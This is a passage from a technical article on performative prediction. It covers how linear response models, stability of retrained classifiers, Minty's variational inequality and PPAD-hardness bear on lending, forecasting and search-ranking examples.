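Applicants respond differently under other costs. In their experiments, Lin and Zrnic raise the change to the power 2.5 or 3 instead of squaring it. The table shows how far an applicant moves one feature when the cost is |d|²/4, |d|³/4, or |d|²/4 plus a fixed fee of 0.1, which might apply if any change requires paperwork.

| Weight on the feature | Quadratic cost | Cubic cost | Quadratic cost plus fixed fee |
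|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 1.80 | 1.10 | 1.80 |

With the cubic cost, a weight four times as large doubles the move. The response has infinite slope at a weight of zero, so the sensitivity L is infinite if the menu includes that weight. With the fixed fee, nobody moves until the weight reaches about 0.32, and then everybody moves at once. If the fee differed from person to person, the mean response would be smooth but still not linear.

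Features also have limits. For example, an applicant with no open credit lines cannot close one. Suppose debts are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a classifier gives everyone a reason to reduce them by 0.1. The mean falls from 0.5 to 0.405, close to the 0.4 that a pure shift would give. If the intended reduction is 0.5, the mean falls to 0.125 instead of 0, and half the applicants end up with no debt. Whole-number features respond in jumps. With a quadratic cost, applicants choose the whole number nearest to x − sθ, so nobody closes a credit line while sθ is below 0.5, and everyone who has one closes it once sθ passes 0.5.

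A pass mark changes the incentive itself. In Lin and Zrnic's version of the cut-off model described earlier, people below the mark move up to it if they can reach it. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the mark is 60, and people can raise their scores by up to 10 points. The tenth of the population between 50 and 60 moves to 60, which raises the mean by 0.5. If the mark rises to 61, the people between 51 and 61 move instead, and the mean is again 0.5 higher than without a mark. A regression of the mean score on the mark would therefore give a slope of zero. But the distribution of scores has changed by 0.19 points in Wasserstein-1 distance, because the cluster of people at the mark has moved with it.

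People who do not know θ exactly may still respond linearly. If each person acts on θ plus a random error that does not depend on θ, the errors only widen the base distribution. If everyone underestimates the weights by half, M is half as large. Slow awareness is more troublesome, because until everyone has noticed the new rule, the data mix old and new behaviour, and a location family can temporarily produce two peaks. Ray, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2022) study the kind of memory described earlier, with a fixed share of people noticing the new rule in each period, in *Decision-Dependent Risk Minimization in Geometrically Decaying Dynamic Environments*. For one street in San Francisco's parking-price trial, they estimate that 4.1% of the remaining adjustment happened each week. After eight weeks, roughly the interval between price changes in the trial, only 28% of the full effect would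 have appeared, so anyone who measured the response then would underestimate it by a factor of more than three.

### Linear changes in probabilities

In lending and medicine, the outcome itself often responds. Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025), in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, study classifiers that give each person a positive or negative label. If p is someone's original chance of the outcome, the chance after deployment is

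- a₁p + a₂ if the label is positive, and
- a₃p + a₄ if it is negative.

They call this linear posterior drift, where "posterior" refers to the probability of the outcome given the features.

One of their examples is a patient whose disease becomes more likely to progress because of the stress of a bad prognosis. A bad prognosis raises the chance of progression from p to (1 − a)p + a, and a good one leaves it unchanged. Suppose a = 0.2 and the classifier predicts progression for 40 of 100 patients. Of those 40, 30 would have progressed anyway, as would 12 of the other 60. On the original data the classifier makes 10 + 12 = 22 errors. After deployment, the expected number of progressions among the 40 is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 40 = 32, which leaves 8 + 12 = 20 errors. The classifier looks more accurate because its bad prognoses cause the disease to progress in two more patients, on average.

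Kirev and colleagues turn this calculation, which uses only the original data and the constants, into an unbiased estimate of the performative risk. They prove that any set of classifiers that is PAC-learnable in the ordinary sense remains so under this drift. A set is PAC-learnable if, given enough data, an algorithm can with high probability get as close as desired to the best classifier in the set. The result concerns performative optimality, not stability, and its main version assumes that the learner already knows how people respond.

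The response here is linear in the probabilities of using each classifier, but not in the classifiers' weights. If a hospital tosses a coin for each patient to decide which of two classifiers to use, the resulting distribution is the average of the two induced distributions. Averaging the two classifiers' weights instead produces a third classifier with its own cut-off, which may label many patients differently from either of the original two.

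Probabilities must also stay between 0 and 1, which limits how strong a linear response can be. Suppose a prediction f, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1, changes someone's chance of default from p to p + sf. Then s must lie between −p and 1 − p. If a lender's applicants have baseline risks from 5% to 60% and s is the same for all of them, s must lie between −0.05 and 0.4. A steeper response is possible only over a shorter range of predictions. For example, the school lottery had a slope of −5, but only between predictions of 0.4 and 0.6.

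So when a single forecast of a yes-or-no outcome can take any value from 0 to 1 and the loss is squared error, a linear response cannot make ρ larger than 1. Steeper responses in such problems, like the payment app's, must flatten somewhere. Lin and Zrnic describe a self-fulfilling response in which the new probability is (1 − s)p + sf for some s between 0 and 1, so it always stays within the limits.

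### Fitting a linear response and bounding the error

A single deployment is often not enough to reveal the response. Suppose the average outcome is cx + sf(x), and the lender has deployed f(x) = bx. The lender can then estimate only the sum c + sb, and more data will not separate the effect of the feature, c, from the effect of the prediction, s. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, the effect of the prediction can be identified if the lender has recorded its predictions and, for instance, randomised them suitably. The guarantees they review fail for a continuous prediction rule with no randomness. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) likewise recommends intervening on predictions and comparing the resulting outcomes. Its sample size estimates assume that the effect is the same for all feature values. The Mexican credit card experiment contradicts this assumption, since lower interest rates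 had no effect on the newest borrowers.

Lin and Zrnic's plug-in method has three steps:

1. Deploy a varied set of classifiers, chosen at random, and collect data under each.
2. Fit a model of the distribution map. For a location family, this means regressing the records on θ by least squares, which gives an estimate of M.
3. Find the classifier with the lowest performative risk under the fitted model, which requires computation but no further deployments.

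Let E be the largest difference, over all θ in Θ, between the true performative risk and the risk under the fitted model. The chosen classifier's true risk is at most E above its modelled risk. Its modelled risk is no higher than the modelled risk of the true optimum, which is at most E above the optimum's true risk. The chosen classifier's true risk is therefore at most 2E above the optimum's.

Lin and Zrnic split E into two parts. The misspecification error comes from using the wrong kind of model and does not shrink with more data. The statistical error falls roughly like 1/√n with n observations, so halving it takes about four times as much data. They compare this with a method that assumes no model of the response, whose error bound falls like n^(−1/(d+1)) for d parameters. With ten parameters, halving that bound takes about 2,000 times as much data. A simple model can therefore do better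 until n is very large, even if it is wrong.

A small example of theirs shows the effect of using a wrong model. A forecaster predicts that an outcome has probability θ, and its true probability is 0.5 + μθ + ηθ². The forecaster leaves out the squared term and fits 0.5 + bθ to data from values of θ spread evenly over 0 to 1. With plenty of data, b approaches μ + 0.75η, which is 0.25 when μ = 0.1 and η = 0.2.

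| | Under the fitted line | In truth |
|---|---|---|
| Stable forecast | 0.667 | 0.649 |
| Optimal forecast | 0.750 | 1.000 |

The fitted line gives nearly the right stable forecast but a badly wrong optimal one, because stability depends only on the response's value at the forecast, while the optimum also depends on its slope. The loss from choosing 0.75 is still small. The true performative risk is 0.219 there and 0.200 at the optimum, a difference of 0.019, whereas the general bound allows a difference of 0.1.

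For stable classifiers, a similar bound follows from the contraction theorem. Suppose that the fitted distribution is within Wasserstein-1 distance e of the true one for every θ, and that the theorem's assumptions hold for the true map with ρ below 1. The model error then moves each refit by at most eβ/γ. Feedback can magnify this, but any stable classifier of the fitted model is still within

(eβ/γ)/(1 − ρ)

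of the true one. At ρ = 0.5 feedback at most doubles the error, and at ρ = 0.9 it can multiply it by ten.

Lin and Zrnic also simulated a response with a linear and a quadratic part, in 5 or 10 dimensions, and fitted a linear model to it. The plug-in method's excess risk quickly approached zero when the quadratic part was absent, but levelled off above zero when it was present. A method that searched without a model improved slowly, and retraining that ignored the feedback soon settled at a suboptimal value. The results were similar in a simulation of 5,000 people with five features, where the true cost function for changing features had an exponent of 2, 2.5 or 3 and the model assumed 2. These experiments support the error bound, but they don't show how far real people depart from linearity, because Lin and Zrnic chose the responses.

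### What measurements of real responses show

One of the more detailed measurements comes from online search, where a ranking is partly a prediction of what people want to click. For *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) built a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results before users saw them. Over five months, 85 participants produced 45,625 usable clicks, 98.9% of them on Google. Google's top result received 43% of clicks in its usual place, 24% when swapped with the second result, and about 16% when swapped with the third.

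The result therefore lost 19 percentage points in the first step down and about 8 in the second. If the two losses had been equal, it would have received only 5% in third place. The effects of different changes were not additive either. On pages with a shopping box, adding adverts and boxes reduced the first result's clicks by 44%, and moving it down one place reduced them by slightly more. If these effects were additive, both changes together would have reduced clicks by at least 88%, but the measured reduction was 66%. A linear response in several parameters requires additive effects, so it would be a poor model here except for small changes.

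The researchers had contacted the participants personally, so the sample may not represent search users in general. However, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that the European Commission had reported an effect of similar size for a two-place move in the United Kingdom.

Some other measurements show how large the response is, but not whether it is linear. *Performative Power* (2022) uses an earlier study of search advertising, in which moving an advert from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per view, or 21% of the second slot's rate. In the Mexican experiment, default fell by an average of 0.08 percentage points for each point cut from the interest rate. Both figures compare two conditions, and a straight line can always be drawn between two points.

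The parking study by Ray and colleagues has the same limitation. They fitted a line to the price and occupancy of each block at the beginning and end of the trial. On one block of Beach Street, occupancy fell by 15.7 percentage points for each extra dollar per hour. Their simulations let prices range from $0 to $8, and over that range the line implies a fall of 126 percentage points. This is impossible, so the true response must bend somewhere. On a block of Hawthorne Street the fitted slope was positive, meaning that occupancy rose with the price. Something other than the higher price probably brought drivers there.

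Before-and-after comparisons cannot separate the response to a price or a classifier from changes that would have happened anyway. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) uses a distribution map that combines a shift caused by the model with one that comes from outside. A parameter α_t sets the balance between them at time t, and α_t = 0 gives the standard framework, in which only the model shifts the distribution. With both shifts, stable classifiers can change over time, so the paper measures an algorithm by its regret, the loss it accumulates relative to a benchmark.

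In a simple case, a fixed share α of the records does not respond to the classifier, and the rest have a mean of m + sθ. The overall mean is still linear in θ, but its slope is (1 − α)s. Outside changes that coincide with a change of classifier can also create a false slope. Suppose occupancy falls by 10 points on streets where the price rises by a dollar, and by 6 points on similar streets where it does not. Then only 4 of the 10 points are a response to the price.

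### A practical test

A linear response is a reasonable assumption if the classifiers under comparison are close together, people benefit a little from every small improvement in their score, and few people are at a limit or cut-off. Interest rates that rise gradually with a risk score meet these conditions better than a rule that rejects everyone above a certain score.

Even a strongly curved response is nearly straight over a short range. In the payment app example, the tangent line to the S-shaped curve at a forecast of 0.25 gives a predicted share of 0.213 for a forecast of 0.30, close to the true share of 0.216. For a forecast of 0.75, the same line gives 0.72, while the true share is 0.84. A forecaster can use the line to help choose the next small adjustment, but not to determine how many stable forecasts there are.

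A lender can check the assumption by deploying three classifiers at the same time to randomly chosen groups: two that it might actually use and the one halfway between them. If the response is linear, then after people have had time to adjust, the mean outcome in the middle group should equal the average of the other two means. If features respond as well, the lender should also compare their spread, because a shift leaves it unchanged and a mixture of two different groups widens it. The groups need to be large. With a default rate of about 20% and 1,000 borrowers in each group, the standard error of the comparison is 1.5 percentage points, so the lender would probably miss a deviation from linearity of less than 3 points. With 10,000 in each group, it could detect a deviation of about 1 point.

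## If two classifiers are stable, is a classifier between them stable?

A classifier between two stable classifiers is not always stable. The payment app had stable forecasts at 0, 1/2 and 1, but a forecaster who publishes 1/4 and retrains will move to about 0.16. Blends of stable classifiers are stable if ρ is at most 1, and also in a wider class of problems where the loss is convex and the field S is continuous and monotone. Both results assume that the menu Θ is closed and convex, so that the blend is available.

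Suppose two teams at a bank retrain from different starting points and each reaches a stable credit score. If the stable classifiers form a convex set, the bank can average the two sets of weights and get another stable score. It can also find the stable score nearest to the one it uses now, because a closed convex set has exactly one point nearest to any given point. If the stable classifiers are isolated points, the average may be unstable, and two stable scores may be equally near the current one.

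### Retraining that never increases distances

The contraction theorem's inequality, ‖G(a) − G(b)‖ ≤ ρ‖a − b‖, implies that retraining never moves two classifiers further apart if ρ is at most 1. Let a and b be stable classifiers with midpoint m.

1. Since G(a) = a, ‖G(m) − a‖ = ‖G(m) − G(a)‖ ≤ ‖m − a‖ = ½‖a − b‖.
2. In the same way, ‖G(m) − b‖ ≤ ½‖a − b‖.
3. Only m lies within half the distance of both a and b, so G(m) = m.

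The same argument works for any other blend, but with two unequal distances that add up to ‖a − b‖. The argument is a short derivation from a textbook fact about maps that never increase distances. *Computational Problems in Metric Fixed Point Theory and their Weihrauch Degrees* (2015) includes the proof and calls it a standard exercise.

It is enough to make the weaker assumption that retraining never moves a classifier further from any stable one. Then, for any θ the lender deploys, every stable classifier is at least as close to G(θ) as to θ. The points at least as close to G(θ) as to θ form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A classifier in all of these half-spaces must be stable, because taking θ to be that classifier gives ‖G(θ) − θ‖ ≤ 0. The stable set is therefore the intersection of Θ with these half-spaces, so it is convex. *Formalization of Two Fixed-Point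 Algorithms in Hilbert Spaces* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof along these lines.

The argument depends on using straight-line distance. Suppose two parameters each lie between −1 and 1, the loss is ½‖θ − z‖², and the average record is (θ₁, |θ₁|). The stable classifiers are those with θ₂ = |θ₁|, which form a V. Both (−1, 1) and (1, 1) are stable, but retraining moves their midpoint (0, 1) to (0, 0). This retraining map never increases distances measured by the largest change in any single parameter, but step 3 fails for that measure because many points lie within half the distance of both ends. The map can increase straight-line distance by a factor of √2, so ρ is above 1.

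In practice, lenders have only nearly stable classifiers. Farina and Perdomo's theorem about random choices among classifiers covers this case. If two classifiers have first-order gaps of at most ε and ρ is at most 1, applying the theorem to a coin toss between them shows that their midpoint has a stability gap of at most ε. Setting ε = 0 gives a second proof that the midpoint of two stable classifiers is stable.

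If ρ is below 1, there is only one stable classifier, so the result is useful only when ρ is exactly 1. To cover more problems with several stable classifiers, we need a condition other than a bound on ρ.

### Minty's half-spaces

A vector field S is monotone if

(S(a) − S(b)) · (a − b) ≥ 0 for all a and b in Θ,

which for a single parameter means that S never decreases. For a convex loss, as shown earlier, the stable classifiers are the solutions θ_S of the variational inequality

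S(θ_S) · (θ' − θ_S) ≥ 0 for every θ' in Θ.

This condition evaluates S at the unknown point θ_S. The mathematician George Minty studied a version that evaluates S at all the other points instead:

S(θ') · (θ' − θ_S) ≥ 0 for every θ' in Θ.

Minty's condition means that, whatever θ' the lender has deployed, a small step from θ' towards θ_S does not raise the loss on the current data, to first order. For a fixed θ', the condition is linear in θ_S, so the points that satisfy it form a half-space (or the whole space, if S(θ') = 0). The points that satisfy it for every θ' are the intersection of these sets with Θ, so they form a closed convex set.

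It remains to show that the two conditions have the same solutions when S is monotone and continuous.

- **From the variational inequality to Minty's condition.** Monotonicity gives S(θ') · (θ' − θ_S) ≥ S(θ_S) · (θ' − θ_S), and the right side is at least 0.
- **From Minty's condition to the variational inequality.** Apply Minty's condition at the point θ_S + a(θ' − θ_S), for a small positive a. After dividing by a, it states that S(θ_S + a(θ' − θ_S)) · (θ' − θ_S) ≥ 0. As a shrinks to 0, continuity gives S(θ_S) · (θ' − θ_S) ≥ 0.

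This equivalence is a textbook result called Minty's lemma. *Beyond Monotone Variational Inequalities* (2023) states it for continuous monotone fields, and *A Projection-Free Algorithm for Variational Inequalities in Hilbert Spaces with Strong Convergence* (2026) uses it to show that the solution set is closed and convex. To apply this to stable classifiers, we only need to add that, for convex losses, a classifier is stable if and only if it solves the variational inequality.

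*On Non-Monotone Variational Inequalities* (2025) treats the two halves of the lemma separately, which shows what still holds without monotonicity. The points that satisfy Minty's condition still form a convex set, and if the loss is convex and S is continuous, they are all stable. But the set may be empty, and there may be stable classifiers outside it.

The loss must also be convex. Let θ lie between 0 and 1, let every record z equal the deployed θ, and let a candidate θ' have loss −z(1 − z)(θ' − z)². The slope at the deployed classifier is always zero, so S is zero everywhere and therefore monotone and continuous. After deploying 0 or 1, all candidates tie, so both are stable. After deploying anything in between, the deployed classifier has the highest loss, so no classifier between 0 and 1 is stable.

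With two or more parameters, if S is monotone but not continuous, a classifier between two stable ones may not be stable. Let θ₁ and θ₂ lie between −1 and 1, and let a candidate θ' have loss yθ'₂. The outcome y is 1 if the deployed θ₂ is positive and −1 if it is negative. If θ₂ = 0, y is 0 when θ₁ is −1 or 1, and 1 otherwise. Then S = (0, y) is monotone, and (−1, 0) and (1, 0) are stable because all candidates have zero loss. Their midpoint, (0, 0), is not stable, because the outcome there is 1 and a candidate with negative θ'₂ has lower loss.

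### How monotonicity relates to ρ

Under the assumptions of the contraction theorem,

(S(a) − S(b)) · (a − b) ≥ (γ − Lβ)‖a − b‖².

To prove this, write H(a, b) for the average slope of the loss at b on the data that a induced, so that S(a) = H(a, a). Then

S(a) − S(b) = [H(a, a) − H(a, b)] + [H(a, b) − H(b, b)].

Only the classifier changes in the first bracket, so strong convexity makes the bracket's inner product with a − b at least γ‖a − b‖². Only the data change in the second bracket. Its length is at most Lβ‖a − b‖, so its inner product with a − b is at least −Lβ‖a − b‖². Adding the two bounds gives the inequality.

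Cutler and colleagues state this as a lemma for Lβ < γ, but the same proof works for any values of Lβ and γ. Since γ − Lβ = γ(1 − ρ), S is monotone whenever ρ is at most 1. If S is also continuous, Minty's description therefore covers every problem that the midpoint argument covered under the contraction theorem's assumptions.

If ρ is below 1, S is strongly monotone, meaning that (S(a) − S(b)) · (a − b) is at least a positive constant times ‖a − b‖². Paccagnan and Campi (2019), in *The scenario approach meets uncertain variational inequalities and game theory*, quote the textbook theorem that a strongly monotone variational inequality on a closed convex set has exactly one solution. This gives a second proof that the stable classifier is unique. Verbree and Cherukuri (2020), in *Stochastic approximation for CVaR-based variational inequalities*, quote a weaker version, in which the product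 only has to be positive whenever a and b differ, and there is at most one solution. This is because adding the variational inequalities for two solutions a and b gives (S(a) − S(b)) · (a − b) ≤ 0, so a = b. The earlier example with θ⁴ in the loss and outcome θ + 0.2 meets this weaker condition even though ρ = 1, because S(θ) = 4θ³ − 0.2 is strictly increasing.

Monotonicity can hold even when ρ is very large, because ρ measures the size of the response but not its direction. With one parameter and squared loss, S is monotone as long as the mean outcome never rises by more than one unit per unit of θ, however steeply it falls. In the school with the narrow lottery, where ρ was 50, S is monotone and there is only one stable prediction, although retraining keeps overshooting it. In the payment app, S is not monotone because the response rises with a slope of up to 1.5.

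A more practical case with many stable classifiers is a credit file that accidentally contains the same feature x twice. Suppose the score is θ₁x + θ₂x, the loss is half the squared error, and the mean outcome is 0.2x plus half the score. Refitting determines only the sum of the two weights, so every pair with θ₁ + θ₂ = 0.4 is stable. These pairs form a line, and all give the same predictions. The loss is convex but not strongly convex, because shifting weight from one copy to the other doesn't change it. Therefore no finite ρ exists, but S is monotone and Minty's description applies.

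### Linear responses without constraints

Suppose the loss is ½‖θ − z‖² and the average record is Aθ + b, for a matrix A and a vector b. The best fit is the average record, and

S(θ) = (I − A)θ − b,

where I is the identity matrix. If the parameters can take any values, θ is stable exactly when (I − A)θ = b. This is a system of linear equations, so the stable set is empty, a single point, a line, a plane or a flat set of higher dimension. Here are some cases with two parameters.

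| Average record | ρ | Stable classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5θ₁ + 0.1, 0.5θ₂ + 0.1) | 0.5 | The point (0.2, 0.2) |
| (θ₁, 0.5θ₂ + 0.1) | 1 | The line θ₂ = 0.2 |
| (θ₁ + 0.1, 0.5θ₂) | 1 | None |
| (θ₁, θ₂) | 1 | The whole plane |
| (3θ₁, θ₂) | 3 | The line θ₁ = 0 |

All of these sets are convex, including the one with ρ = 3. Here convexity follows from linearity, even if the field S is not monotone, because averaging two solutions of a linear system gives another solution.

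A linear response does not always make S linear, though. Suppose a lender predicts an outcome y with a slope θ times a single feature x, under the loss ½(θx − y)². Let y always be 2, and let deploying θ change everyone's feature to x = 1 + θ. This is a location family, so the response is linear. But the slope of the loss is x(θx − y), which multiplies the feature by itself, and so

S(θ) = (θ + 2)(θ + 1)(θ − 1).

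The stable slopes are −2, −1 and 1. The slope −1 is stable because the feature is then 0 for everyone, so all slopes fit equally badly. The midpoint of −1 and 1 is 0, which is not stable because the feature is then 1 and refitting gives a slope of 2. Assuming a location family and ordinary regression therefore does not guarantee that the stable set is flat or convex.

### What constraints change

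Now let a forecaster choose θ between 0 and 1, under the loss ½(θ − y)², and let the mean outcome be

½ + k(θ − ½).

The response is linear for every k, and ρ = k when k is positive. The forecaster refits by choosing the allowed value nearest to the mean outcome.

| k | Mean outcome | Stable values | Refit after deploying 1/4 | Stability gap at 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9θ + 0.05 | 1/2 | 0.275 | 0.0003 |
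| 1 | θ | Every value | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 1.1θ − 0.05 | 0, 1/2 and 1 | 0.225 | 0.0003 |
| 2 | 2θ − 0.5 | 0, 1/2 and 1 | 0 | 0.0313 |

At k = 2, deploying 0 leads to a mean outcome of −0.5, and the closest allowed forecast is 0. Deploying 1 leads to a mean outcome of 1.5, and the closest allowed forecast is 1. Both are stable only because forecasts cannot go below 0 or above 1. The value 1/4 lies between two stable values but is not stable, so linearity does not guarantee a convex stable set when there are constraints. No stable value satisfies Minty's condition here, since S(θ) = 0.5 − θ is decreasing.

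A continuum of stable values appears only at k = 1. There is one stable value when k is slightly below 1 and three when it is slightly above. A bank that finds two different stable scores under a strongly convex loss knows that ρ is at least 1, but it shouldn't assume that their average is stable. It can check by deploying the average and refitting.

The damage is small when ρ is only slightly above 1, as the last column shows. An inequality that Farina and Perdomo prove on the way to their theorem gives a general bound. If a and b are exactly stable and Lβ is at least γ, the stability gap at their midpoint is at most

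(5/8)(Lβ − γ)R²,

where R is the diameter of Θ. At k = 1.1 this guarantees a gap of at most 0.0625, which is far more than the actual 0.0003.

There can be many isolated stable classifiers. If there are d parameters and each behaves like the forecast with k = 2, independently of the others, then each can be 0, 1/2 or 1, which gives 3ᵈ stable classifiers. With ten parameters there are 59,049. The stable set also depends on the shape of Θ. If Θ is a disk of radius 1 around the origin and the average record is 2θ, each point on the edge is the best fit to the data it produces. The stable set is the edge of the disk and its centre.

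Linearity still gives a partial guarantee when straight edges or flat faces bound the menu. Suppose S is linear, apart from a constant, and the same constraints bind at two stable classifiers a and b. For example, both might have the same weights at zero and all other weights inside their limits. Then a, b and any blend of them have the same allowed directions. None of these leads downhill at a or b, and S at the blend is the same blend of S(a) and S(b), so none leads downhill at the blend either. The blend is therefore stable, whatever the value of ρ. In the example with k = 2, different constraints bind at 0, 1/2 and 1, so the guarantee does not apply.

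### A weak response to a loss without curvature

If the loss has no curvature, a classifier between two stable ones can be unstable even when the data's response to the classifier is linear and very weak. Suppose θ lies between −1 and 1, every outcome y equals sθ for a small positive s, and a candidate θ' has loss −yθ'. On the data θ induces, the candidate's loss is then −sθθ'. The best candidate is 1 if θ is positive and −1 if θ is negative, and all candidates tie if θ is 0. The stable values are therefore −1, 0 and 1, however small s is.

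This example differs from the earlier one with loss yθ only in the minus sign, which makes S(θ) = −sθ decreasing. In the earlier example, S(θ) = sθ was increasing and 0 was the only stable value. If we add a penalty of (γ/2)θ'² to the loss, S becomes (γ − s)θ. The three stable values remain while γ is below s, every value is stable at γ = s, and only 0 is stable once γ exceeds s.

As in the example with loss yθ, retraining changes the classifier a lot but reduces the loss very little. After deploying 1/2, which is not stable, switching to 1 would reduce the loss on the current data by only s/4.

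### Does linearity make a stable classifier easy to find?

Without constraints, a classifier between two stable ones is also stable, at least when the loss is ½‖θ − z‖² and the data z have mean Aθ + b after θ is deployed. A lender whose classifier has d parameters can learn A and b from d + 1 deployments, one as a baseline and one for a change in each parameter, if sampling error is negligible. It can then find the stable classifiers by solving the d linear equations θ = Aθ + b.

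Constraints make the calculation much harder. If the only constraint is that parameters can't be negative, each parameter of a stable classifier is either positive with a slope of zero, or zero with a slope that isn't negative. Finding such a point is called a linear complementarity problem. According to Paccagnan and Campi, monotone variational inequalities can be solved efficiently, but without monotonicity even linear complementarity problems are NP-complete, which puts them among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Since A and b can be anything, finding a stable classifier under this constraint, or establishing that none exists, is just as hard.

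On a bounded menu a stable classifier always exists here, so the problem is to find one. The relevant class of problems is PPAD, which can be pictured as a huge maze of one-way corridors where each room has at most one way in and one way out. You start at a dead end, a room with a way out but no way in. The path from there can't loop back, because that would give some room an extra way in, so it must stop at another dead end. The task is to find any dead end other than the starting room. Checking any one room is quick, but the number of rooms grows exponentially with the length of the maze's description, and the path may pass through most of them.

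PPAD consists of the problems that one can translate into such a maze. They include finding an approximate fixed point of a continuous map and finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in PPAD. Anagnostides and colleagues call such an algorithm unlikely. Nobody has proved that no such algorithm exists, and a proof would also show that P differs from NP.

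In January 2026, Anagnostides and colleagues proved that finding a nearly stable classifier is PPAD-hard even for the loss ½‖θ − z‖², a linear response and parameters between 0 and 1. They measure stability by the first-order gap, with tolerance ε. The problem is hard even among cases where

ρ ≤ 1 + ε/0.0147.

For a tolerance of 0.001, this is about 1.07. If the tolerance shrinks, the hard cases move closer to 1.

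The proof starts from a variational inequality with a field Cθ + c that earlier work had shown to be PPAD-hard to solve within an error of about 0.0147. The population's average record is then set to

θ − κ(Cθ + c), with κ = ε/0.0147.

The records are almost equal to the classifier θ, and the small difference encodes the hard problem. S(θ) is θ minus the average record, so S(θ) = κ(Cθ + c). A classifier with a first-order gap of at most ε therefore solves the original problem to within ε/κ = 0.0147. Multiplying a vector by C never makes it longer, so the sensitivity is at most 1 + κ.

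The difficulty comes from the number of ways constraints can bind. If A and b are known and each of the d parameters lies between 0 and 1, a computer can try all 3ᵈ combinations of parameters at 0, at 1 or in between. Each combination leaves linear equations and inequalities that are easy to solve. Ten parameters give 59,049 combinations, which is manageable, but a hundred give about 5 × 10⁴⁷. A linear response therefore makes the problem easy when there are few parameters and their limits are simple.

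Without linearity, two parameters can be enough for PPAD-hardness. Anagnostides and colleagues prove this for bounded convex menus of other shapes, such as a disk, and for ρ as close to 1 as one likes. These results require the allowed error to shrink exponentially with the length of the problem's description.

### How many times would a lender have to retrain?

The limit that PPAD-hardness places on computing time depends on an unproved belief about the class PPAD. Anagnostides and colleagues also prove a limit on the number of deployments, which doesn't depend on that belief. It applies to any procedure that learns about the population only by deploying a classifier θ and seeing the retrained classifier G(θ). In the worst case, the number of deployments needed to find a point with a small retraining distance grows exponentially with the number of parameters. This holds even when the tolerance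 is fixed and ρ exceeds 1 by only a multiple of that tolerance.

The construction uses a map T. Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis proved in 1989 that finding an approximate fixed point of this map takes exponentially many evaluations. The average record is (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ), for a small λ. The lender learns only T(θ) by retraining from θ, so it faces the same search as someone who evaluates T one point at a time.

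The map T is not linear, and this lower bound doesn't carry over to linear responses if the lender sees the records themselves, because d + 1 deployments would reveal A and b, as before. The lender would then have all the information it needs, but the calculation could still be hard.

### The narrow range just above 1

When ρ is at most 1, the ellipsoid method described earlier efficiently finds a nearly stable classifier. Anagnostides and colleagues show that efficient algorithms also exist for ρ slightly above 1, in a range that depends on the tolerance ε. The table omits constant factors in the second and third rows.

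| ρ | Worst-case difficulty |
|---|---|
| At most 1 | Time polynomial in d and log(1/ε) |
| Up to about 1 + ε⁴ | Time polynomial in d and log(1/ε) |
| Up to about 1 + ε | Time polynomial in 1/ε |
| From about 1 + 68ε | PPAD-hard, even with a linear response |

The third row relies on a 2025 result by Jelena Diakonikolas about maps that increase distances slightly. The second row's algorithm is much faster for high precision, but its range is tiny, since ε⁴ is only 10⁻⁸ at ε = 0.01.

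The fourth power comes from taking two square roots when converting errors. The algorithm first finds a weighted collection of classifiers and takes their mean. It works with the field θ − G(θ), which is monotone when ρ is at most 1 and nearly monotone when ρ is slightly larger, so the mean nearly satisfies all of Minty's inequalities, with an error proportional to ρ − 1. Converting this into an error in the ordinary variational inequality takes one square root, and converting that into a retraining distance takes another. Anagnostides and colleagues leave open whether a better method could extend the range of ρ to about 1 + ε at the same speed.

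All the hardness results concern worst cases. The forecast with k = 2 has a ρ well above 1, but its three stable values are easy to find by hand. A problem with a large ρ and a monotone S is also easy to solve. A lender with ρ above 1 can't count on an efficient method, but its problem may not be hard.

### Is strategic classification easier?

The hard examples let the population respond in any linear way, while the response in strategic classification has more structure, so Anagnostides and colleagues treat strategic classification separately. They suspect that finding a stable classifier in the ordinary model, where the costs of changing features are fixed, may be easier than the general problem, but its difficulty is still an open question.

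They do prove PPAD-hardness for an extension in which the institution's choice of classifier also affects people's costs, for instance through audits or penalties. The proof turns a two-player game into such a problem. One player's moves become classifiers, and the other's become ways of changing features. The costs are large enough to outweigh the benefit of a positive label, so they can reproduce the second player's payoffs. Both sides may choose at random, so "stable" here means a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies. The argument doesn't apply to the ordinary model, where costs do not depend on the classifier.

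Another of their theorems covers the ordinary model but concerns optimality. Suppose the institution changes the label it gives to one type of person at a time, and stops when no single change would improve its accuracy after people react. Finding such a stopping point is PLS-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in a broad class of local search problems. Each step improves accuracy, so the search must end, but it may take exponentially many steps.

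## Can the available classifiers be treated as a convex set?

Most of the theorems so far assume that Θ is convex. This is easy to arrange when each classifier is described by a list of weights, because the lender can usually let each weight take any value in a range. But the theorems also require the loss to be convex in the weights, and a neural network's loss is often convex only in its predictions. One can describe a classifier by its predictions instead, but then the set of available prediction functions has to be convex, and for many common kinds of classifier it is not.

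### Averaging weights and averaging predictions

Let f_θ(x) be the prediction that classifier θ makes for a person with features x. A class of predictors is convex if every weighted average of two members' predictions is also in the class. Averaging two classifiers' predictions is different from averaging their parameters. For example, suppose one rule accepts everyone with a score of at least 0.4 and another accepts everyone with a score of at least 0.6. Averaging the cut-offs gives a rule with a cut-off of 0.5. Averaging the predictions gives a value halfway between reject and accept for everyone who scores at least 0.4 but below 0.6, which no cut-off rule can produce.

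| Class of predictors | Convex? | Average of two members |
|---|---|---|
| Linear scores θ · x | Yes | The linear score with the averaged weights |
| All functions of x | Yes | Another function of x |
| Weighted ensembles of a fixed list of models | Yes | The ensemble with the averaged weights |
| Probabilities from logistic regression | No | Usually not a logistic curve |
| Yes-or-no rules | No | "Half yes" wherever the two disagree |
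| Neural networks of a fixed size | Usually no | May need a network twice as wide |

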